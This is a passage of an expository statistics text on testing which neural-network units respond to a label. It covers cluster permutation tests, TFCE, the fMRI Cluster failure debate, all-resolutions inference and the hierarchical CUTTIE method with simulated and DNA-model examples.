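Researchers deciding which neurons to follow up can base the cut-off on the value of finding a responsive neuron and the cost of a follow-up experiment, instead of on convention. In the layer described earlier, 100 of 4,096 neurons respond to positive reviews and the test has 80% power at the 0.05 level. If finding a responsive neuron is worth ten times the cost of a follow-up, then a neuron is worth following up when its chance of being responsive is at least 10%. A neuron with a p-value of exactly 0.05 has a chance of only about 6%. The break-even p-value is about 0.03, and it would be lower if fewer neurons responded or follow-ups cost more.

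## Testing groups of neighbouring units, with and without a threshold

The corrections above treat a layer as a list of separate neurons. Brain-imaging researchers often test groups of adjacent voxels instead, because a real response usually covers many neighbouring voxels. An effect too weak to pass a correction in any single voxel may still be detectable when the voxels are tested together. A scan shows which voxels are adjacent, but the neurons in an ordinary network layer have no natural neighbours, so researchers who apply this method to networks must first decide which neurons count as neighbours.

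### The cluster permutation test

The standard version comes from a 2007 paper by Maris and Oostenveld. Knieper, Müller-Voggel and colleagues (2026), in *A unified framework for spatially resolved cortical activation analysis*, describe how it works. In the terms used here, the researcher takes these steps:

1. Score every unit, for example by dividing its effect by the standard error.
2. Keep the units whose score reaches a cluster-forming threshold.
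3. Join kept units that are neighbours into clusters.
4. Add up the scores in each cluster. The total is the cluster's mass.
5. Shuffle the labels, repeat steps 1 to 4, and record the largest mass. Do this B times.
6. Give each real cluster the p-value (1 + number of shuffles whose largest mass is at least the cluster's mass) / (B + 1).

The last two steps are the permutation test on the maximum score, with clusters in place of neurons.

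Suppose eight units in a row have scores of 0, 1, 2, 2, 1, 0, 3 and 0, and each unit's neighbours are the ones directly beside it. A threshold of 1 gives two clusters, a group of four units with a mass of 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 6 and a single peak with a mass of 3. At a threshold of 2.5, only the peak remains.

The null distribution also depends on the threshold. Suppose that at a threshold of 1, 40 of 999 shuffles produce a cluster with a mass of at least 6, giving the group a p-value of 0.041, and 300 produce one with a mass of at least 3, giving the peak a p-value of 0.30. At a threshold of 2.5, few shuffles produce any cluster, so the peak's p-value might be 0.03. Raising the threshold makes the test less sensitive to broad, weak effects and more sensitive to narrow, strong ones. A researcher who tries both thresholds and reports only the better result has run two tests, which raises the false-positive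 rate.

### What a significant cluster supports

The p-value applies to the cluster as a whole. If the group of four is significant, the researcher can conclude that at least one of its units responds to the label, but not that all four do. The two outer units each have a score of 1, which is common in noise, and may be included only because they are next to stronger units. The larger the cluster, the less precisely she can locate the effect. If a cluster of 500 units is significant, she knows only that the effect is somewhere among them.

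Knieper and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Sassenhagen and Draschkow, who pointed out that researchers often draw precise conclusions about location or timing that the test doesn't support. A recent example is *Structure leads and dominates comprehension in naturalistic reading* (Wang, Wu and Li, 2025), which uses an existing dataset of brain activity and eye movements from 12 people reading sentences from film reviews. Wang, Wu and Li tested clusters of adjacent time points for an effect of a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical structure. Based on the significant time windows, they report that the effect appears as early as 108 milliseconds before the eyes reach the word.

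The start of a significant window depends on the cluster-forming threshold, so it is a mistake to treat it as an estimate of when an effect begins. A stricter threshold would usually shorten the window, and a looser one would lengthen it. Wang and colleagues' figure of 108 milliseconds depends on the window, but their eye-movement evidence that structure guides reading before the eyes land on a word does not. In a network, it would be the same mistake to publish a list of 30 sentiment neurons after finding one significant cluster of 30.

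The test doesn't estimate effect sizes either, and it summarises a cluster as a single mass even when neighbouring units in it differ greatly. Knieper and colleagues propose replacing the test with a regression that estimates the effect at each location from 500 overlapping local curves. In their simulations, the regression recovers localised effects that are hard to detect with cluster tests.

### Cluster failure

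Shuffling takes computing time, so for many years brain-imaging researchers mostly used formulas to work out how large a cluster could be by chance. In *Cluster failure*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016) checked these methods on real scans of 499 healthy people resting without a task. They invented a task schedule, such as ten seconds on and ten seconds off, and analysed the scans as if the participants had followed it, so any significant result was a false positive.

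They ran about 3 million such group analyses with three common software packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI. Each analysis had a nominal FWER of 5%, so about 5% of them should have produced a finding. An earlier version of the work, *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (2015), gives the main rates.

| Method | Analyses with at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| Single voxels, formula-based correction | 5% or less, often well below |
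| Clusters, formed at p = 0.01, formula-based | Up to 60% |
| Clusters, formed at p = 0.001, formula-based | Much lower, but usually above 5% |
| Any cluster of about 10 voxels at p = 0.001, no further correction | 50% to 90% |
| Clusters, permutation test comparing two groups | About 5% |

One FSL setting was an exception, with rates often below 5% even for clusters. The informal rule in the fourth row was common, and it resembles the one used in the dead salmon analysis, which required three adjacent voxels at the same level.

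The distribution of single-voxel scores across the null analyses closely matched the theoretical one in every package, except under that FSL setting. The errors came instead from assumptions about how voxels depend on each other. SPM and FSL use random field theory, which treats a brain map as smooth noise and calculates how large a cluster such noise can produce. For clusters, the theory assumes that the correlation between two voxels falls with distance along a particular bell-shaped curve, and that the noise is equally smooth throughout the brain. In the real scans, correlations extended much further than the curve predicts, and smoothness varied from region to region.

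Long-range correlations make large clusters more common in noise than the formula predicts. This also explains why the threshold mattered so much. Clusters at p = 0.001 are small and depend mainly on short-range correlations, but they are larger at p = 0.01, so the formula's error at long distances has more effect. The permutation test measures the largest cluster directly in shuffled data, so it doesn't assume any particular shape for the correlations.

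### The replies

In *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, Flandin and Friston (2017) argue that the results support random field theory when researchers use it properly. The theory's formulas for cluster size are approximations that hold only at high thresholds, so its failure at p = 0.01 was already known and expected. They consider p = 0.001 usually strict enough, and suggest that the threshold is probably too low if clusters have more than one peak. When they repeated a two-group comparison at p = 0.001, with voxels close to their original size, they found acceptable error rates. In a commentary on *Cluster failure*, Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017) report that results from random field theory depend heavily on the voxel size to which scans are resampled. The original study had used the default of 2 mm.

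Flandin and Friston's other objection is that, in the tests of a single group, every participant had the same invented schedule, so anything in the scans that followed it by coincidence would appear in everyone and count as a false positive. The permutation test's false-positive rate also exceeded 5% in some single-group analyses, which suggests that the data did contain something systematic.

Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols tested this explanation in *Cluster failure revisited* (2018). They gave each participant a different random schedule, and the error rates did not fall. They traced the excess in the permutation test to artefacts in the scans, especially around a large vein, that correlated by chance with the invented schedules in many participants. These artefacts cancel out when two groups are compared, but not when one group is tested alone. The permutation test had the intended error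 rate after they removed the artefacts with software, which they retrained for one of the three sites, and used two-sided tests. FSL's formula-based test still did not, even at p = 0.001. Flandin and Friston were right that the scans contained more than noise, but this explains only part of the excess.

A stricter significance level does little to help a test whose formula is wrong. In 18,000 further analyses with the formula-based method, lowering the nominal FWER from 5% to 1% removed about 31% of the false positives, when it should have removed 80%.

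The most quoted number from *Cluster failure*, 40,000, was the approximate size of the whole brain-imaging literature, but readers took it as the number of invalid studies. In *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), on the NISOx blog, Nichols regrets the figure and estimates that about 3,500 papers used clusters formed at p = 0.01 or a looser level. Another 13,000 or so used no correction. The team's 2018 estimate is about 2,500 out of 23,000 studies. These papers are not all wrong, since a large cluster with a p-value far below 0.05 might survive a better analysis.

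Researchers who study networks can easily run the same kind of check. They can assign random labels to the texts 1,000 times, repeat the whole analysis each time, including any step that selects units, and count the runs that produce a finding. If the nominal false-positive rate is 5%, the count should usually be between 36 and 64.

### Threshold-free cluster enhancement

Threshold-free cluster enhancement (TFCE), which Smith and Nichols published in 2009, avoids choosing a cluster-forming threshold by combining all of them. It gives each unit v a new score:

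TFCE(v) = ∫ e_v(h)^E × h^H dh, for h from 0 to h_v

Here h is a threshold and h_v is the unit's original score. The extent e_v(h) is the number of units in the cluster that contains v at threshold h. The exponents E and H set the weights of the extent and the threshold. Smith and Nichols recommended E = 0.5 and H = 2 for three-dimensional scans, so support from a cluster grows with the square root of its size and the square of the threshold.

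In the row of eight units, each of the two units with a score of 2 belongs to a cluster of four units at a threshold of 1 and a cluster of two at a threshold of 2. With thresholds in steps of 1, each has a TFCE score of √4 × 1² + √2 × 2², or about 7.7. The peak is a cluster of one unit at every threshold, so its TFCE score is 1² + 2² + 3² = 14. TFCE therefore ranks the peak first, while cluster mass at a threshold of 1 ranks the group first.

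To get p-values, the researcher applies the permutation test on the maximum score to the units' TFCE scores.

*Cluster-based computational methods for mass univariate analyses of event-related brain potentials/fields* illustrates the difference with two artificial effects in brain recordings, a brief one of 25 microvolts at three electrodes and a longer one of 7 microvolts at eight. Scoring by cluster size ranks the weaker effect higher because it covers more electrodes and time points. Cluster mass also ranks it higher, but by a smaller margin. Threshold-free cluster enhancement (TFCE) ranks the stronger effect higher and preserves the shape of both.

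### Choices that remain in TFCE

The ranking still depends on the exponents. If E and H are both 1, the group overtakes the peak, as the last row of this table shows. The exact values come from calculating the integral without steps.

| Score | Centre of the group | Peak |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster mass, threshold 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Cluster mass, threshold 2.5 | None | 3 |
| TFCE, E = 0.5 and H = 2, steps of 1 | 7.7 | 14 |
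| TFCE, E = 0.5 and H = 2, exact | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| TFCE, E = 1 and H = 1, exact | 5.0 | 4.5 |

*Selection of a Model of Cerebral Activity for fMRI Group Data Analysis* (2010) similarly criticises TFCE for replacing one parameter, the threshold, with two others, E and H. It also notes that Smith and Nichols tested the method on a wide range of datasets and found that it was not very sensitive to E and H. Those datasets did not come from neural networks, so a researcher who applies TFCE to a layer of neurons would have to check its sensitivity again.

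The analyst must also choose which units count as neighbours. If units two places apart count, the group and the peak merge into one cluster with a mass of 9 at a threshold of 1. TFCE scores change less, because the merger affects only low thresholds. The exact score at the centre of the group rises from 3.97 to 4.05, and the peak's rises from 9.0 to 9.4.

TFCE gives every unit its own p-value, but a significant unit does not necessarily have a real effect, because part of its score comes from its neighbours. An isolated unit with an original score of 1 has an exact TFCE score of 0.33, while a unit with the same original score at the edge of the group of four has 0.67. An unresponsive unit can therefore reach significance because it is next to a strong cluster.

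For the same reason, TFCE lacks subset pivotality, the condition that real effects elsewhere do not change the null distribution of the unresponsive units. *Selection of a Model of Cerebral Activity for fMRI Group Data Analysis* concludes that simulations support the method's validity but nobody had yet proved it mathematically. The shuffling test is still valid for the claim that an effect exists somewhere on the map.

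### Exact TFCE

Most software calculates the integral in steps. FSL, for instance, uses 100 equally spaced thresholds between zero and the highest score. Chen, Weeda and colleagues (2026), in *eTFCE*, calculate it exactly. A unit's cluster changes size only at thresholds equal to some unit's score, so between two such thresholds the extent is constant and the integral has a simple formula. If τ₁, τ₂ and so on are the thresholds at which the cluster changes, up to the unit's own score, and τ₀ is zero, then

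TFCE(v) = 1/(H + 1) × Σ e_v(τ_i)^E × (τ_i^(H+1) − τ_(i−1)^(H+1)).

For the centre of the group, this gives ⅓ × (√4 × (1 − 0) + √2 × (8 − 1)), or 3.97.

The algorithm sorts the units by score and adds them one at a time, starting with the highest. Each new unit joins the clusters of any neighbours already added. One pass finds the clusters at every threshold, and the computing time grows almost in proportion to the number of units.

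On seven brain-imaging comparisons with 5,000 shuffles each, the exact version took on average 71.3% of FSL's time. It made at most 0.5% of voxels newly significant and at most 1.5% no longer significant, mostly voxels near the 0.05 significance threshold. The approximation with 100 steps was already good, so the exact version's main benefits are speed and one fewer setting that can differ between programs. The user still has to choose E, H and the neighbourhood.

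For networks, it is more useful that the algorithm takes any graph as input. It needs a list of units and a list of the pairs that count as neighbours, but no coordinates.

### Neighbours in a network

The neurons in an ordinary layer are numbered in an arbitrary order. A researcher can renumber the neurons of a hidden layer, moving their weights with them, without changing the network's output. But the result of a cluster test based on the numbering would change. If the eight scores from the example are reordered as 2, 0, 1, 3, 2, 0, 1, 0, the peak is now in a cluster of three with a mass of 6. The two neurons with a score of 2 had the same TFCE score before, but now one has 2.7 and the other 3.9.

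Some parts of a network do have a natural order. Tokens and layers come in sequence, and units in the convolutional layers of an image network correspond to positions in the image. A researcher who measures how well a probe predicts sentiment at each token position can join adjacent positions into clusters, much as Wang and colleagues join adjacent time points, but the result then applies to a stretch of text rather than a group of neurons.

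### Clusters in a topographic language model

Another option is to train a network whose neurons have positions. Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, trained a language model roughly the size of the smallest GPT-2 and placed the 784 units of each layer on a 28 by 28 grid. They trained it to predict the next word and to minimise a spatial penalty of ½ × (1 − corr(r, d)), where r lists the correlations between the activations of pairs of units and d lists the inverse of the distances between the same pairs. The penalty is low if nearby units have similar activations and distant ones do not. The model scored 0.71 on a grammar benchmark and 0.68 on a set of language-understanding tasks, while an otherwise identical model without the penalty scored 0.76 and 0.65.

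Rathi and colleagues looked for units that respond to language by comparing activations on 160 sentences and 160 strings of made-up words. They tested every unit and applied an FDR correction at 0.05 across all layers. To form clusters, they started from the most selective unit in a layer and repeatedly added the most selective neighbour, as long as it was significant. When no neighbour qualified, they started a new cluster. At the end, they discarded clusters of fewer than 10 units.

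Unlike in a cluster permutation test, each unit in a TopoLM cluster has passed a corrected test of its own, which is stricter than a cluster-forming threshold. But Rathi and colleagues report no test of the clusters themselves, such as a comparison with the largest cluster under shuffled labels, and no error rate for the 10-unit minimum. The FDR correction limits the average share of false positives in the whole list, not within each cluster. If 5,000 of the model's 18,816 units passed, up to 250 of them could be false on average. Training has made neighbouring units similar, so false positives would tend to occur side by side, and some could form a cluster of 10 or more. The study's strongest safeguard is that Rathi and colleagues measured the clusters' responses on different texts from those used to find them.

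The researchers also measured how clustered the maps are with Moran's I, which is near 1 if neighbours have similar scores and near 0 if scores are scattered at random. For the contrast between verbs and nouns, it was 0.48 in TopoLM and 0.11 in the model without the spatial penalty. Part of the reported clustering comes from blurring the activations across the grid, which the researchers did to imitate a brain scanner. Blurring raised the value to 0.81 in TopoLM and to 0.60 in the other model, where the units' positions are arbitrary.

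A map can also be strongly clustered without any significant units. Rathi and colleagues ran the same analysis on Topoformer-BERT, an earlier model with a spatial layout. With one set of verbs and nouns, Moran's I was about 0.6 before any blurring, yet no unit was significant after FDR correction. If neighbouring units have correlated activations, chance differences between verbs and nouns are also similar across neighbours, so the map looks smooth. A high Moran's I is therefore evidence that the units are arranged by similarity, but testing for an effect requires shuffling the labels.

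### Building a graph from the network

In an ordinary layer, a researcher can define neighbours by similarity. She can connect two neurons if their activations correlate above 0.3 over a set of texts, or two autoencoder features if their decoder directions are nearly parallel. She can then run a cluster permutation test or exact TFCE on this graph. The 0.3 limit is another cut-off, and it affects which neurons can form a cluster. Arranging the units in a tree of correlated groups avoids this cut-off but requires a different test.

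Decoder directions are fixed once the autoencoder is trained, so a graph built from them doesn't depend on the test texts unless the autoencoder was trained on those texts. A graph built from correlated activations can use the same texts as the test if it ignores the labels. Shuffling the labels doesn't change the activations, so the graph stays the same, and if no neuron has any link to the label, the real labelling is as likely as any shuffled one. A real effect can still influence the graph, because neurons that respond to sentiment are correlated for that reason. This complicates claims about one particular cluster when there are real effects elsewhere.

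If the labels are used to build the graph, the test can fail completely. Suppose a researcher has 4,096 independent neurons, none of which responds to sentiment, and she connects to one another all those whose correlation with the label is at least two standard errors from zero. About 186 neurons do so by chance, and at a cluster-forming threshold of two standard errors, they form one cluster. She then shuffles the labels but keeps the graph. In a typical shuffle, only about eight of the 186 reach the threshold again, so the original cluster is over 20 times larger than the shuffled ones and is practically always significant. To avoid this, she has to rebuild the graph in every shuffle or build it from separate texts.

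Even with a valid graph, the test is more sensitive for some neurons than for others. A large set of highly correlated neurons will often produce a large cluster in shuffled data, which raises the score that every other cluster needs to pass. A neuron with few neighbours may then need a much higher score than it would in a test of single neurons.

These proposals are largely untested on networks. No published study is known to apply TFCE to the units of an artificial network, and TopoLM didn't use a cluster permutation test, though it was an obvious candidate for one. This is weak evidence that no TFCE study exists, since researchers may use other names for similar methods. The most similar known test is by Hod and colleagues, who compared groups of neurons with random groups of the same size. It shows whether a group is unusual for its layer, but it doesn't involve neighbours or a cluster-forming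 threshold.

### All-resolutions inference

A researcher who finds a cluster usually wants to know how many of its units have a real effect. All-resolutions inference gives a lower bound on this number for any group of units, no matter how she chose the group.

The method uses only the units' p-values. Let m be the number of units tested. If the tests are independent, or positively dependent in the way that BH requires, then with probability at least 1 − α, at most u − 1 of the unresponsive units have a p-value of uα/m or less, simultaneously for every whole number u from 1 to m. For u = 1, this is Bonferroni's guarantee that no unresponsive unit has a p-value of α/m or less. To find the bound for a group, the researcher counts the units in the group with a p-value of uα/m or less and subtracts u − 1. At least that many units in the group must be responsive. She does this for every u and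 keeps the largest result. The full method replaces m with an estimate of the number of unresponsive units, which can raise the bound slightly.

For example, suppose a cluster in a layer of 4,096 neurons contains 50 neurons, each with a p-value of 0.0002. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.05/4,096, or about 0.000012, so none of the 50 passes. With u = 17, the limit is 17 × 0.05/4,096, or about 0.00021, and all 50 p-values are below it. At most 16 unresponsive neurons can have p-values this low, so at least 34 of the 50 are responsive, with 95% confidence. The researcher can report that at least 68% of the cluster responds to sentiment, although she can't say which neurons. BH would select all 50, but its 5% is an average over many studies, not a bound for this list.

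The bounds hold for all possible groups at once, because the statement about unresponsive units does not depend on the choice of group. The researcher can therefore look at the results first, try several cluster-forming thresholds, and report the bound for whichever cluster she finds interesting. She can even use the labels to build her graph. For the cluster of 186 unresponsive neurons in the earlier example, the bound would be zero in at least 95% of studies. The group can also be any other set of units, such as all of layer 5 or the 100 features most active on film reviews, so the method works in networks without any definition of neighbours.

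A researcher can also begin by choosing the minimum share of voxels in a cluster that must be active. *Adaptive Cluster Thresholding with Spatial Activation Guarantees Using All-resolutions Inference* (2022) introduced this approach with an algorithm that finds the largest clusters meeting the chosen minimum, such as 70%. The cluster-forming threshold then varies across the brain with the strength of the effects in each region. In one comparison with a minimum of 90%, all of these clusters were inside those produced by a conventional fixed threshold. A search took an average of 0.006 seconds on one dataset, so users can try many values and watch the clusters shrink or split as the minimum rises.

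The drawback is lower sensitivity to weak effects. If the 50 neurons each had a p-value of 0.001 instead of 0.0002, u would have to be at least 82 before any of them counted. Subtracting 81 from 50 gives a negative number, so the bound would be zero, even though only about four neurons in the whole layer should have p-values that low by chance. A cluster permutation test might find the same group significant, but it would show only that at least one of the 50 responds.

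## Testing a tree of correlated units from the top down

The tests described so far are marginal: they measure each neuron's association with the label without accounting for the other neurons. Suppose neuron A responds to positive reviews and its activation has a correlation of 0.3 with the label. Neuron B responds to exclamation marks and has a correlation of 0.5 with A, because enthusiastic reviewers use more of them. If B has no other link to sentiment, its correlation with the label is 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.15. With 2,000 reviews, this is almost seven standard errors from zero, so B passes a marginal test under any of the standard corrections, even though it adds no information about the label once A is known.

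A conditional test would exclude B. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) defines conditional importance as the information that one variable carries about the outcome given all the others. But if the layer contains two copies of neuron A, neither adds information about the outcome given the other, so the test misses both.

This problem also affects neurons that are correlated but not identical. Paillard, Collas and colleagues (2025) note in *Hierarchical Variable Importance with Statistical Control for Medical Data-Based Prediction* that, in a linear model with two variables, the conditional importance of each variable is proportional to 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.9, each neuron has only 19% of the importance it would have if the two were uncorrelated, and a researcher needs about five times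 as many inputs to detect it. At 0.99, she needs about 50 times as many.

The right test depends on the claim. A researcher who wants to find every neuron she could read sentiment from needs a marginal test. If she wants neurons that hold information found nowhere else in the layer, she needs a conditional test and a way to handle neurons that duplicate each other.

### From single variables to clusters

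Statisticians met this problem in regression, where tests of individual variables have little power if the variables are highly correlated. Meinshausen (2008), in *Hierarchical testing of variable importance*, proposed testing clusters of such variables instead. The method first tests all variables together, then moves to smaller clusters as long as the results are significant. In genetics, where neighbouring variants are often almost interchangeable, *Hierarchical inference for genome-wide association studies* (2018) recommends testing groups for the same reason, because the data can't identify the effect of a single variant well enough.

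*Hierarchical Testing in the High-Dimensional Setting with Correlated Variables* (Mandozzi and Bühlmann, 2013) extended the method to linear models with more variables than observations. Paillard and colleagues replaced the linear model with a measure that works for any predictive model. They swap a group's values for random ones that are plausible given the other variables, then record how much the model's error rises. They applied this to an Alzheimer's disease classifier whose inputs were tissue densities in 116 brain regions, with correlations of up to 0.94.

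CUTTIE (Cluster-tree Unit Top-down Testing of Independence with Error control) applies the same idea to units inside a network. The 2026 method comes from *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing*.

### The procedure

For one layer of a trained network, the researcher takes these steps:

1. Score every unit on every input.
2. Use one sample of inputs, the clustering sample, to arrange the units in a tree. The root is the whole layer, each cluster splits into two smaller ones, and the leaves are single units.
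3. Use a separate sample, the inference sample, to test whether the root carries information about the target.
4. If the test rejects the null hypothesis, test the two clusters below it. Continue down each branch until a test fails to reject.

The null hypothesis for a cluster is that its units' scores carry no information about the target beyond that in the scores of the layer's other units. If the target has several classes, such as cell types, CUTTIE first subtracts the average over classes from each response, so the tests concern differences between classes.

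The score can be the unit's activation or its relevance, which is the part of the network's output for a given class that passes through the unit. Activations show which units encode information about the target, whether or not the network uses that information. With relevance scores, CUTTIE finds units that the network uses differently for different classes, in a way that is also informative about the target.

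The tree comes from complete-linkage clustering. The distance between two units is 1 minus the absolute correlation of their scores, and the distance between two clusters is the distance between their least correlated units, taking one from each cluster. Suppose units 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.9, units 2 and 3 of 0.8, and units 1 and 3 of 0.5. Units 1 and 2 merge first, at a distance of 0.1. Unit 3 joins them at a distance of 0.5, despite its strong correlation with unit 2, because it is less correlated with unit 1. Clusters that form at small distances therefore contain only units that are strongly correlated with one another.

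For a cluster C of |C| units in a layer of M units, the adjusted p-value is

p_adj = min(1, p × M/|C|).

For a layer of 32 units, CUTTIE tests the whole layer at the full significance level of 0.05, a cluster of eight units at 0.0125, and a single unit at about 0.0016, the Bonferroni threshold. A made-up layer of eight neurons shows how the search proceeds.

| Cluster | p-value | Adjusted p-value | Next step |
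|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 0.001 | 0.001 | Test both halves |
| 1 to 4 | 0.004 | 0.008 | Test both pairs |
| 5 to 8 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Stop |
| 1 and 2 | 0.006 | 0.024 | Test each neuron |
| 3 and 4 | 0.03 | 0.12 | Stop |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.32 | Stop |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.16 | Stop |

The researcher reports that neurons 1 and 2 together carry information about the target that the other six don't. She can't say whether one or both of them carry it. She ran seven of the 15 possible tests.

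### Why the error rate holds

The family here is the whole tree, and a null cluster is one whose null hypothesis is true. Before CUTTIE can reject a null cluster, it must reject every cluster above it, including the largest null cluster that contains it. Limiting the chance of rejecting any of these largest null clusters therefore limits the chance of rejecting any null cluster.

The largest null clusters don't overlap, because any two clusters in a tree are either nested or separate, and a largest null cluster can't lie inside another null cluster. Each such cluster C passes its test with probability at most α|C|/M. Their sizes add up to at most M, so the probabilities add up to at most α.

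This argument requires the researcher to fix the tree before computing any p-values. It also requires each p-value to be valid, meaning that under a true null hypothesis, the probability that it is at most u is no greater than u, for any u. The tests can depend on one another in any way, and any valid conditional test can be used. A tree built from a separate sample meets the first requirement even if it groups the units badly. Bad grouping reduces power and makes the clusters harder to interpret, but it doesn't increase the error rate.

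*Group Inference in High Dimensions with Applications to Hierarchical Testing* (2019) describes hierarchical testing as a hybrid. The procedure applies a Bonferroni correction, weighted by cluster size, within each level of the tree. It doesn't correct between levels, but it stops when a test fails. The large clusters near the root therefore need only a small correction.

*The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control* (Goeman and Solari, 2010) derives the guarantee from a general theorem and shows how to gain some power, for example by replacing M with the number of units not yet selected individually, much as Holm's procedure improves on Bonferroni. For linear models, *A sequential rejection testing method for high-dimensional regression with correlated variables* (Mandozzi and Bühlmann, 2015) presents a method that also gains power by using earlier rejections and works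 for any collection of clusters, not only a tree.

CUTTIE doesn't use another improvement, which goes back to Meinshausen and doubles the level for single units in a symmetric tree. The improvement assumes that once a pair has been correctly rejected, at least one member must have a false null hypothesis. This assumption fails for redundant neurons, because two exact copies can be informative as a pair although each has a true null hypothesis given the other. If the layer contained only those two, the improvement would test each copy at 0.05 and could raise the FWER to as much as 0.10.

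### The test at each cluster

CUTTIE tests conditional independence with the generalised covariance measure, which Shah and Peters (2018) developed for this purpose in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*. Shuffling the labels would not give a valid conditional test, because it breaks their link with all neurons, including those outside the cluster.

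To test a single neuron, the researcher predicts the target from the other neurons, predicts the neuron's own score from the other neurons, and keeps the prediction errors of both regressions. If the neuron has no further information about the target, the two errors are uncorrelated. For input i, let y be the target, s the neuron's score, and ŷ and ŝ their predictions. The product of the errors is

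R_i = (y_i − ŷ_i) × (s_i − ŝ_i),

and the test statistic over n inputs is

T = √n × (average of R) / (standard deviation of R).

Under the null hypothesis, T approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond about ±1.96 is significant at 0.05. To test a cluster, CUTTIE computes T for each unit and class, using only units outside the cluster as predictors, and takes the largest absolute value. It gets the p-value by simulating normal variables with the same correlations as the products and recording the largest one in each simulation.

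The p-value's reliability depends on the accuracy of the two regressions. Shah and Peters require the product of their mean squared errors to shrink faster than 1/n, which holds if each error shrinks faster than 1/√n. Many regression methods achieve this, but not for every relationship. In one experiment, the target and the tested variable both followed the same rapidly oscillating function of a third variable, and had no other connection. With 100, 1,000 or 10,000 observations, a fast enough oscillation pushed the false-positive rate above 5%. The regressions failed to capture the oscillation, so it remained in both sets of errors and made them correlated.

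No other conditional test avoids this problem entirely. Shah and Peters prove that if the conditioning variables are continuous, a test that is valid for every possible case of the null hypothesis has no power against any alternative. Their proof works by hiding a copy of one variable in the low-order digits of another. This makes the first variable redundant but changes the data so little that no finite sample can reveal the difference. Researchers therefore have to rule out some relationships in advance. With the generalised covariance measure, they do this by choosing a regression method, whose accuracy they can at least check.

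The test also misses some real information because it detects only an average correlation between the errors. Like the difference between averages, it misses a neuron if positive reviews raise its activation as often as they lower it. It also misses a neuron whose link with the target is positive in some contexts, negative in others, and zero on average.

A top-down search can also miss neurons that this statistic would detect individually. At the root there are no other units to use as predictors, so the test is marginal. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, with a correlation of 0.99, and the target depends on the small difference between them. If both activations have a standard deviation of 1 and the noise in the target has a standard deviation of 0.1, each neuron's correlation with the target is only about 0.06, but about 0.8 after conditioning on the other neuron. With 500 inputs,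 the root test would usually fail, and CUTTIE would stop before reaching the single-neuron tests, which would succeed. The paper's appendix describes a statistic that could detect this pair by combining all the products instead of taking the largest, but the paper does not evaluate it.

### A simulation with known answers

To check the error rate and power, the CUTTIE researchers built a network whose informative units they knew. Its inputs are random DNA sequences of 512 letters. Each of 32 eight-letter patterns, or motifs, appears in a sequence with probability 0.3, and each of the 32 units detects one motif. The target has four responses, one per class, and each is the sum of four motif indicators plus noise. The units fall into four groups of eight.

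| Units | Motif affects the target | Network uses the unit | Informative by activation | Informative by relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 9 to 16 | Yes | No | Yes | Not tested, relevance is always zero |
| 17 to 24 (shortcuts) | No | Yes | No | No |
| 25 to 32 | No | No | No | Not tested, relevance is always zero |

The researchers ran 200 repetitions at each of five sample sizes, from 200 to 4,000 inputs, with half of the inputs for the tree and half for the tests. They compared CUTTIE with three ways of choosing single units:

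- A flat conditional test checks each unit given all the others, with a Bonferroni correction.
- A marginal test checks each unit by itself, also with a Bonferroni correction.
- Top-k selection takes the 16 units with the highest average activation, or the eight with the highest average relevance, and tests nothing.

CUTTIE's FWER stayed close to 0.05 in every scenario. With independent motifs, its power rose with cluster size and approached 1 with 2,000 or more inputs. It found units 1 to 16 with activations, but only units 1 to 8 with relevance scores.

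Top-k selected at least one uninformative unit in almost every repetition and found about half of the informative ones, no matter how many inputs it had. The researchers gave it the correct number of units to select, but average activation and relevance don't depend on the target, and in this design they have the same distribution for informative and uninformative units, so top-k was in effect picking units at random. The result is a fair warning against ranking units by relevance alone, but it isn't evidence against rankings that use the target, such as a ranking by correlation.

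Looking at the selected units would not have exposed the mistakes. In one repetition, five of the eight units that top-k selected were shortcuts, and maps of the input letters that contributed to their relevance showed motifs as clean as those of the real units.

In a second scenario, the units were imperfect detectors that sometimes missed their motif or fired on a similar one. This lowered CUTTIE's power but did not raise its error rate. With the less accurate detectors, power approached 1 only with 2,000 or more inputs.

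In the third scenario, each shortcut had a correlation of 0.5 with a real unit. With enough inputs, the marginal test selected the shortcuts along with the real units, just as it would select the exclamation-mark neuron, so its FWER approached 1. CUTTIE's FWER remained near 0.05.

With relevance scores and at least 2,000 inputs, however, CUTTIE also selected shortcuts 21 to 24, whose motifs have no effect on the target. Their real partners, units 9 to 12, have zero relevance because the network doesn't use them, so CUTTIE removes them before testing. The shortcuts then carry information that no remaining unit has, so the null hypothesis is false and selecting them does not count as an error. But a biologist who concluded that the motif affects the response would be wrong.

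The fourth scenario tested redundancy by giving units 1 to 4 a correlation of 0.9 with units 5 to 8. CUTTIE rejected at least one cluster within almost every pair, even with 200 inputs. The flat conditional test needed 2,000 inputs to find a unit in the pairs as reliably. The tree has no advantage for identifying single units, because both methods test them at the same level. CUTTIE needed 2,000 inputs to detect single units reliably with activations, and 4,000 with relevance.

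Paillard and colleagues handle redundancy by dividing a cluster's importance between its two halves, and repeating this down to single variables. Each redundant variable then gets a share instead of nothing. The shares are partly a matter of convention, since no data could show which of two exact copies holds the information.

### Selecting units in a DNA model

The researchers then applied CUTTIE to a trained convolutional network that reads 512 letters of zebrafish DNA and predicts how accessible that stretch is in 12 types of embryonic cell. Accessible DNA is often involved in switching genes on or off. The network has 352 units in five layers, and CUTTIE selected 112 of them after testing their relevance scores.

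The researchers tested each layer at a level of 0.005, so the FWER over all five layers is at most 0.025. They also arranged the cell types in a tree to find out which types a unit distinguishes. They assigned half of each layer's level to differences among all 12 types and split the rest among ten smaller groups of types. If all 128 units of the first layer were tested, a unit would need a p-value below about 0.00002 for the overall comparison and 0.000002 for one of the smaller groups.

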